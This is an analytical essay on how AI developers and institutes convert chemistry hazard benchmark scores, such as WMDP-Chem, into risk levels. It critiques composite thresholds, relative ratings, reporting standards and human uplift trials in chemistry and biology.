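Developers and institutes often turn benchmark scores into a risk level, such as "Limited" or "yellow zone", by comparing the scores with a reference point. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses scores from human experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from Reflection, compares the company's open model with other open models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) compare Amazon's models with a written description of a dangerous capability. All four reports include WMDP-Chem, the public hazard benchmark.

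| Models | WMDP-Chem score | Compared with | Stated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 models tested in Shanghai, July 2025 | 53.2% to 79.4% | Experts' 43.3%, combined with four other benchmarks | Most may be in the yellow zone |
| Nova Premier, 2025 | 66% | Written threshold | Within threshold |
| Nova 2.0 Lite, 2026 | 71% | Written threshold | Below threshold |
| Beam, November 2026 | 62.4% | Open models scoring 58.6% to 78.2% | Limited |

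The risk levels don't follow from the scores alone. Beam scored 62.4%, 19 points above the Shanghai laboratory's expert baseline, yet Reflection gives it the lowest-sounding rating in the table.

### The 43.3% baseline

The Shanghai laboratory uses two thresholds, a yellow line and a red line. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one past the red line should not be developed or deployed further until the risk is reduced. The human baseline for WMDP-Chem is 43.3%, the average score of two experts who worked without outside resources.

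The laboratory tested 18 models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All 21 configurations beat the experts. Even Llama-3.1-8b-instruct, a small open model, beat them by 10 points.

Random answers would average 25% on these four-option questions, so after the usual correction for guessing, the experts knew only about 24% of the answers. Two people are also too few to establish what experts in general would score. But the exact baseline makes little difference here, because 20 of the 21 configurations would still have passed it if it had been 10 points higher.

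A human baseline is most useful for ruling a capability out. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a poor score on an easy test can be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, while a good score may only mean that it needs more testing. Every model scored above the WMDP-Chem human baseline of 43.3%, so the baseline could not rule out a capability in any of them.

### One line from five benchmarks

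The laboratory's yellow line for chemistry combines WMDP-Chem with four other benchmarks. Two more measure knowledge: 675 ChemBench questions on toxicity and safety, and 870 items on predicting whether molecules are toxic. The other two, HarmfulQA and the chemistry part of SOSBench, measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. So that a higher figure always means safer, the laboratory converts each accuracy into an error rate before averaging all five into a "safety score". The line itself is

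(56.7 + 20 + 20 + 80 + 80) / 5 = 51.3%

and a model whose safety score is lower has crossed it. The 56.7 is the two experts' error rate on WMDP-Chem. The 20s assume that experts would get 80% on the other two knowledge tests, a figure the laboratory calls preliminary, and the 80s are refusal rates that it thinks models should reach. Only one of the five numbers therefore comes from testing people.

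By this measure, 20 of the 21 configurations crossed the line, though OpenAI's o4-mini did so by only 0.3 points. The laboratory gives no sensitivity analysis for the line, but its published scores are enough for a leave-one-out check. The table shows the line recalculated from the remaining benchmarks after each one is removed in turn.

| Benchmarks included | Line | Configurations past the line, out of 21 |
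|---|---|---|
| All five | 51.3% | 20 |
| Without WMDP-Chem | 50.0% | 16 |
| Without the ChemBench questions | 59.2% | 20 |
| Without toxicity prediction | 59.2% | 20 |
| Without HarmfulQA | 44.2% | 4 |
| Without SOSBench | 44.2% | 20 |
| The three knowledge benchmarks only | 32.2% | 0 |
| WMDP-Chem only | 56.7% | 21 |

The laboratory calls this a threshold for hazardous chemical knowledge, but no configuration crosses it on knowledge alone. The result depends mostly on HarmfulQA, on which ten of the 21 configurations refused fewer than 10% of the requests. It also depends heavily on the laboratory's assumption that experts would score 80% on the two toxicity tests. If the laboratory had assumed 60%, 13 configurations would have crossed the threshold on knowledge alone.

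The laboratory concludes only that it can't rule out that most models are in the yellow zone. It says a firmer claim would need detailed threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a model and how.

That conclusion also covers only models available by July 10, 2025. Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from February 2026, covers newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but it updates five other areas of risk and has no new chemistry results. The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists version 1.5 as the current one, so its readers could easily assume that the chemical finding covers the newer models too.

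### Comparison with other models

Reflection's "Limited" rating means a model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and does not materially expand threats relative to comparable open models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this kind of reasoning a relative capability assessment, in which evaluators infer a new model's risk by comparing it with models already tested.

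There is a good argument for a relative rating. GLM-5.3, which anyone can already download, scored 78.2% on WMDP-Chem, so withholding Beam would not keep the knowledge in this benchmark from anyone. The weakness is that the standard rises as better models are released. If ten companies each released a model that beat the previous best by 2 points, every release might look immaterial, although the last model would be 18 points ahead of the first. A relative rating also doesn't show whether the whole group is dangerous.

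Reflection's likelihood scoring may have lowered Beam's result because it gave the models no chance to reason before answering. In the Shanghai tests, where models wrote out their answers, reasoning raised WMDP-Chem scores from 54.7% to 61.8% for Qwen-3-8b, from 60.3% to 67.2% for Qwen-3-32b and from 72.3% to 75.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Beam is built for reasoning and might well gain several points too if allowed to reason. The other models might gain more or less than Beam, so its rank among them is also uncertain.

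Reflection cautions against reading too much into a high WMDP-Chem score. That caution applies equally to a low score, because a model that recalls less than its rivals could still be better at planning or troubleshooting. Reflection also cites outside testing and the practical barriers to misuse in support of its rating, but WMDP-Chem is the only chemistry benchmark in its assessment.

### Written thresholds

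Amazon's threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. A model crosses it by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy such a weapon, and that helps materially more than public tools do. No WMDP-Chem score corresponds to this, so people have to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

For Nova Premier, that judgment relied on very little evidence about chemistry. After the benchmark tests, the outside assessor Nemesys Insights chose 120 prompts for experts to examine, 60 on synthetic biology and 60 on microbiology and delivery systems. It concluded that the model had a capability necessary but not sufficient to cross the threshold for biological threats. Amazon then declared the model safe for release with respect to all four kinds of weapon.

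The assessment of Nova 2.0 Lite added a Nemesys Insights study with nearly 800 participants, which placed the model below the threshold for chemistry. Krishna and colleagues also added a test in which models identify 105 chemicals from images of their structures and either answer or refuse questions about them. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 71% on WMDP-Chem against Nova Premier's 66%, but on the image test it came between Nova Premier and the older Nova Pro. Whether the newer model shows more knowledge of hazardous chemistry than Nova Premier therefore depends on the test. The 5-point gain on WMDP-Chem is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent, and Amazon reported the best of three reasoning settings for the newer model.

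According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the policies of the AI developers xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers' policies. Under such a policy, replacing a benchmark could change a model's risk level even if nobody's assessment of the model had changed.

### A chemical risk index

Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework behind the Shanghai report with the laboratory, runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, its summary of results for the third quarter of 2025, reports that the chemical risk index rose by 17% in a year, even though WMDP-Chem scores rose only slightly and refusal rates on the chemistry part of SOSBench barely improved.

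These findings can all be true because the 17% refers to the highest index that any model had reached so far. One unusual model can raise this maximum, and later models with a lower index don't reduce it. The maximum therefore doesn't show that chemical risk rose and then fell in the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families.

An index that combines capability with safeguards can also exaggerate small changes. A hypothetical index might multiply a model's knowledge score by the share of harmful requests it answers. A model with 75% on knowledge that answered 40% of harmful requests would score 30. One with 78% that answered 45% would score 35.1, which is 17% higher, although its knowledge score is only 3 points higher.

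Concordia AI found consistently low risk in the GPT and Claude families, which include some of the most capable models. Their place in the index must depend heavily on their safeguards, so the index is not a ranking of chemical knowledge. The summary gives neither the formula for the index nor a sensitivity analysis.

### Biology as a stand-in for chemistry

Many reports assess chemical and biological risk together but test mostly biology. Reflection based Beam's biological rating on seven benchmarks and a small trial with people, but used only one benchmark for its chemical rating. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of developers' tests, lists one company's benchmarks as three in biology and one in chemistry, WMDP-Chem. Reed and colleagues examined reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5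 Pro. They list 12 benchmarks or benchmark versions, of which only WMDP, in the Gemini report, has a chemistry part.

The conclusions still often cover biology and chemistry together. OpenAI rated its ChatGPT Agent "High" in a single biological and chemical domain. Under the joint heading "Chemistry & biology", the UK AI Security Institute reports that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, protocol generation and laboratory troubleshooting. Its Chemistry QA results support the claim about open-ended questions in chemistry, but the headline doesn't separate chemistry from biology for protocol generation or troubleshooting.

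The Shanghai laboratory puts biology first because it considers biological threats cheaper, easier to conceal and more capable of disrupting society. Biology also has more benchmarks, and chemistry evaluators face the legal risks described earlier. If general ability drives scores in both fields, evaluators might learn most of what they need to know about chemistry from a biology benchmark.

The Shanghai scores provide a test of that last argument. Only 28 of the 210 pairs of configurations (13%) change order between WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. The biology ranking therefore predicts the chemistry ranking fairly well, though not at the top, where o4-mini was first in biology and sixth in chemistry, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was sixth in biology and first in chemistry. The ranking on BioLP-Bench, in which models look for mistakes in biological protocols, is less predictive and differs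 from the chemistry ranking on 56 pairs (27%). Claude 4 Sonnet came second on BioLP-Bench and 13th on WMDP's chemistry questions, possibly in part because it refused to answer some of them.

Benchmarks that rank models similarly can still show different changes between releases. Nova 2.0 Lite scored about 2 points lower than Nova Premier on WMDP's biology questions but 5 points higher on its chemistry questions. If Amazon had tested only biology, hazardous knowledge would have seemed to fall slightly.

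Biology results are a particularly poor guide to safeguards in chemistry. All 21 configurations in the Shanghai tests refused fewer harmful requests in the chemistry part of HarmfulQA than in the biology part. GPT-4o refused 93.3% in biology and 10.4% in chemistry. The laboratory concluded that models have weaker safeguards in chemistry, but in its own SOSBench results, 18 of the 21 refused more often in chemistry. The chemical requests in HarmfulQA may simply look less harmful than the biological ones. HarmfulQA largely determines which models cross the chemical yellow line, so it is worth checking how harmful its chemical requests are.

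Biology benchmarks about viruses and laboratory protocols also hardly test planning syntheses or predicting the properties of molecules, the skills involved in the misuse that concerns the OPCW working group. The Nova 2.0 Lite study gives a further reason not to use results in one field to judge risk in another. It found no concerning uplift in biology, where Amazon had run most of its benchmarks, but a meaningful gain in the radiological part, which had no benchmark of its own. Amazon responded by adding safeguards.

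Not everyone agrees that biology should come first. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a medium-sized open model, considers an attacker working at home and excludes biological weapons because they need specialised equipment. Chemistry matters more for that attacker. The choice of field depends on the attacker evaluators have in mind, so a report that tests only biology should explain why the attacker it considers would not use chemistry.

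### What the STREAM standard would reveal

STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks. A model report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Only information in the report itself counts, not details that readers would have to look up in the original benchmark. Several criteria would help a reader notice when the choice of benchmark or the test conditions affected the results.

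| What the developer should report | What a reader could notice |
|---|---|
| Number of items, and how any subset was chosen | A change of subset between releases |
| Answer format and any departure from the usual method | An effect of format, as in the o1 and o3 case |
| Active safeguards and elicitation | Refusals counted as errors, or more effort for the new model |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | A gain small enough to be chance |
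| Results under alternative conditions | A gain that appears in only one setting |
| Human baseline, and how the people's test differed | A model that took an easier test than the experts |
| Scores that would rule a capability in or out, and when the developer set them | A threshold chosen after the results were known |

The last item would be especially useful in a report like Reflection's. Its chemical assessment describes the 408 questions and the scoring method in detail, but doesn't give a score that would have led to a different rating.

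The checklist has no item for benchmarks that a developer ran but did not report, although McCaslin and colleagues discuss selective disclosure as a known problem. It also has no item for whether developers who replace a benchmark ran the new model on the old one as well. A developer could meet every criterion for each benchmark it published and still have chosen the ones that suited it. The standard also covers only reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can meet every criterion if the developer describes it well.

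Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports, all from before its publication. For most benchmarks, two analysts scored the report separately before settling disagreements with a third, and the companies could object. Counting criteria that a report met at least partly, the results were:

- o3 met 11 of the 20 that applied to ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk.
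- Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 for its best-documented benchmark.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any benchmark, and WMDP, the only one with chemistry in it, was among those with 5.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, and it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so the model looked like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to the six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three and plausibly level with them on the rest.

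Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met any of the other seven. For example, none included a sample question or described what results would have changed the company's conclusion about the model's capabilities.

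## If several benchmarks agree, does that show what a person could do with the model?

Even if a developer documented its tests perfectly and all six of its benchmarks put its new model ahead, readers would not know whether the model helps anyone do chemistry. Sensitivity analyses test only whether a result is stable, meaning that it stays much the same when evaluators change the benchmarks. A stable result is valid only if it also reflects what evaluators want to measure, which for safety is usually what a person could achieve with the model's help.

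### Errors that benchmarks share

Benchmarks sometimes agree because they are all wrong in the same way. Suppose each of n benchmarks misjudges practical capability by a shared error with a standard deviation of b, plus a separate error of its own with a standard deviation of e. The typical error of their average is then

√(b² + e²/n)

If the shared error b is 8 points and the benchmark-specific error e is 6, the average of six benchmarks has a typical error of 8.4 points, and sixty benchmarks would only reduce it to 8.0. Evaluators can't detect the shared error by comparing the benchmarks, because it moves every score together. If they estimated the error from the disagreement between six benchmarks, they would get a standard error of 6/√6, or 2.4 points, and be far too confident.

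Chemistry benchmarks could easily share such an error. Nearly all rely mostly on text and single attempts, and give the model a clear question that someone else has already formulated. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, an essay by a chemist who works on AI evaluations, describes how laboratory work can differ. A chemist who sees a spot in an unexpected place on a chromatography plate may have a good idea what it means from having seen many others, but struggle to put that knowledge into words.

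### Two studies with people in chemistry

The direct way to find out whether a model helps people is to measure uplift, the gain in a person's performance from using it. Scale AI did this with DualChem. Sehwag reports that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one, which roughly doubled their odds of a correct answer. Even with a model, they scored only about as well as the average model working alone, and well below the best.

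Sehwag's announcement doesn't specify how many people took part, which model they used, how Scale assigned them to groups or how long they had. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would be about 5 to 27 points with ten people in each group and about 13 to 19 with 100. The announcement also doesn't specify whether people without a model could search the web. If they couldn't, some of the gain may have come from having any way to look things up.

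*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, found less benefit. The participants had taken at least one college chemistry course but had no chemistry degree. They wrote plans for a fictional chemical attack, which nobody carried out. One group of 47 had only web search, another of 45 had a model, and a third of 45 planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

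The experts rated 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans as expert-level, yet the study found no technical uplift in chemistry. Both can be true because uplift depends on how well people would have done with a search engine. The study also counted a gain as uplift only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans, so a smaller benefit could have gone uncounted. The study may overlap with the Nova 2.0 Lite assessment, which Nemesys also carried out.

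Both studies tested what people could write. Neither shows what they could do in a laboratory.

### Novices on biology problems

Biology has more detailed evidence. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between using models and using only the web. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task, either with models or with only the web. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

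In the study, novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate as those without, at just over 17% compared with about 5%. The study's best-known result puts this at 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. The gain of about 12 percentage points is smaller than the 16 points on DualChem, although the odds rose by a factor twice as large.

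| Problem set | Novices, web only | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | — | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% on average | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | — | 25.3% | 49.2% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | — | 42.2% | 60.5% | — |
| Humanity's Last Exam | — | 27.8% | 21.1% for the best | — |
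| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | — | — |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no models, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on the same tests. Some of the novices' lead could be due to the extra time.

On most question sets, the best model working alone did better than the novices who were using models. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly, and a novice overrules it on a random quarter of the questions and gets 5% of those right. Together they will score only 39%. Most of Zhang and colleagues' participants tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred more tended to do better. A person who could tell when the model was wrong would raise its score, so the same model might help an expert more than a novice.

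Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception. Assisted novices outscored even the best model on it, but a few participants found that its questions were available online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The result is therefore weak evidence that people and models do better together.

Models also gave no measurable benefit on Long-Form Virology. Zhang and colleagues think this is because both groups received the key research paper, so nobody needed a model to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result harder to interpret.

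### From the screen to the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. They chose models that had done well on three biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the leading model had outscored 94% of expert virologists. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the models and the web or the web alone. The novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, working on tasks that represented steps in producing a virus.

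Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The table compares this result with the two studies that reported accuracy on problems.

| Source | Task | Without a model | With a model | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag | Written chemistry questions | About 32% | About 48% | 2.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Biology problems at a computer | About 5% | About 17% | 4.2 |
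| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.8 |
| Hong and colleagues | Main laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The laboratory result does not rule out a useful effect. So few people finished the sequence that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which is the size of the DualChem gain. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so an effect as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found would probably have shown up. People with models also got further on average, and at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, a larger share of them had completed the step.

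*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The two biology studies used models of the same generation, which supports this inference, but their participants and tasks differed. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws a similar distinction when discussing tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol. CSIS points out that this was evidence about writing protocols, not about producing anything.

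### How much of the barrier is practical skill?

One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Written benchmarks test little of it. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos let them watch someone do the work.

The trial's own records suggest that poor advice mattered too. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for one task that combined computer analysis with bench work. Of the 60 people with access to models who requested materials, only 29 had a workable plan on their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part may therefore have been as high as 41%. That figure could overstate the ability of novices in general,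 since people who settled on the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench.

Many of the other 31 had failed before their laboratory skills could make a difference. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written prompts better. A repeat of the trial could well find more uplift. Benchmarks with expertly written questions would not have revealed the problem with prompts, even if many such benchmarks agreed.

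In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision, but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. If so, inexperience is a much weaker barrier to tasks that need only basic techniques. Their estimates come from scientists' experience in biology, not from a trial.

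### Why biology may be a poor guide

Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of whether models help people do chemistry in a laboratory. Even in biology, such trials can take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. McCaslin and colleagues add that practical tasks in both biology and chemistry can put participants at greater risk of injury.

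The biology trial can't fill this gap, because some of its participants' worst problems came from analysing DNA sequences, which has no close counterpart in most chemical work. Chemists run into different problems, and a model may be better or worse at preventing those.

*It's time we took chem out of chem bio* points out that living organisms can multiply after release, whereas the harm from a chemical is limited by how much someone has made. Making a larger amount requires different skills and equipment from making a trace in a laboratory, and a benchmark that asks about facts or small-scale procedures will not measure those skills. The essay also argues that questions about known dangerous substances cannot show whether a model can deal with an unfamiliar molecule, because the possible molecules and reactions are practically unlimited.

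Without a trial, we can't tell from these differences whether uplift is smaller or larger in chemistry than in biology. A model might help more in chemistry if, for instance, a chemist could describe the state of a reaction more easily than a biologist could describe the health of a cell culture.

### Images, tools and automated laboratories

Models may eventually help with some of the skills that written benchmarks miss. The same essay suggests that models able to interpret images could learn to recognise a reaction mixture that looks wrong, or to identify a compound from its spectrum. Hong and colleagues' trial probably understates this kind of help, since 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image. Software tools can also do calculations and database searches that a novice would get wrong.

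Automated laboratories could go further by reducing the need for manual skill, but the evidence so far is thin. *LabVLA* (2026), which describes a model for controlling laboratory robots, reports tests mostly in simulation, plus four real benchtop tasks on one type of robot. Its developers say a substantial gap remains between these results and a system that people could trust with a real experiment.

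Chemistry also makes automation harder. *Safe(r) self-driving labs* warns that a model trained on published results may not allow for impurities in the cheaper reagents a laboratory uses. A model can be right about the reaction and still push equipment beyond its limits. Images and tools therefore seem to be narrowing the gap in interpretation and planning faster than robots are narrowing it in physical work.

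### What studies with people add to a sensitivity analysis

A study with human participants gives evaluators an independent result to compare with the benchmark scores. It can expose an error that all the benchmarks share, which reweighting or removing benchmarks cannot do.

A human study doesn't remove the problem of selection, because its designers still have to choose the task, the participants and the models. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the difference between novices with and without models ranged from a gain of 61 points on one coding task to a loss of 5 on Long-Form Virology. A study that had used only one of these tasks would have reached a very different conclusion. Human studies, like composite scores, need sensitivity analyses because their results depend on these choices.

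Trials also can't keep up with new models. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. The trial had about 76 people in each group, but it would have needed more than 300 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from the 6.6% completion rate. Developers are unlikely to run such a trial for every release, so evaluators will continue to depend on benchmarks between trials.

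The most useful chemistry trial would test whether benchmark scores predict uplift. Researchers could give the same harmless laboratory task to several groups, each using a model with a clearly different score, and to a control group using only the web. If higher-scoring models helped people more, evaluators would have a reason to trust those benchmarks for later models. If they didn't, adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not help evaluators predict uplift.
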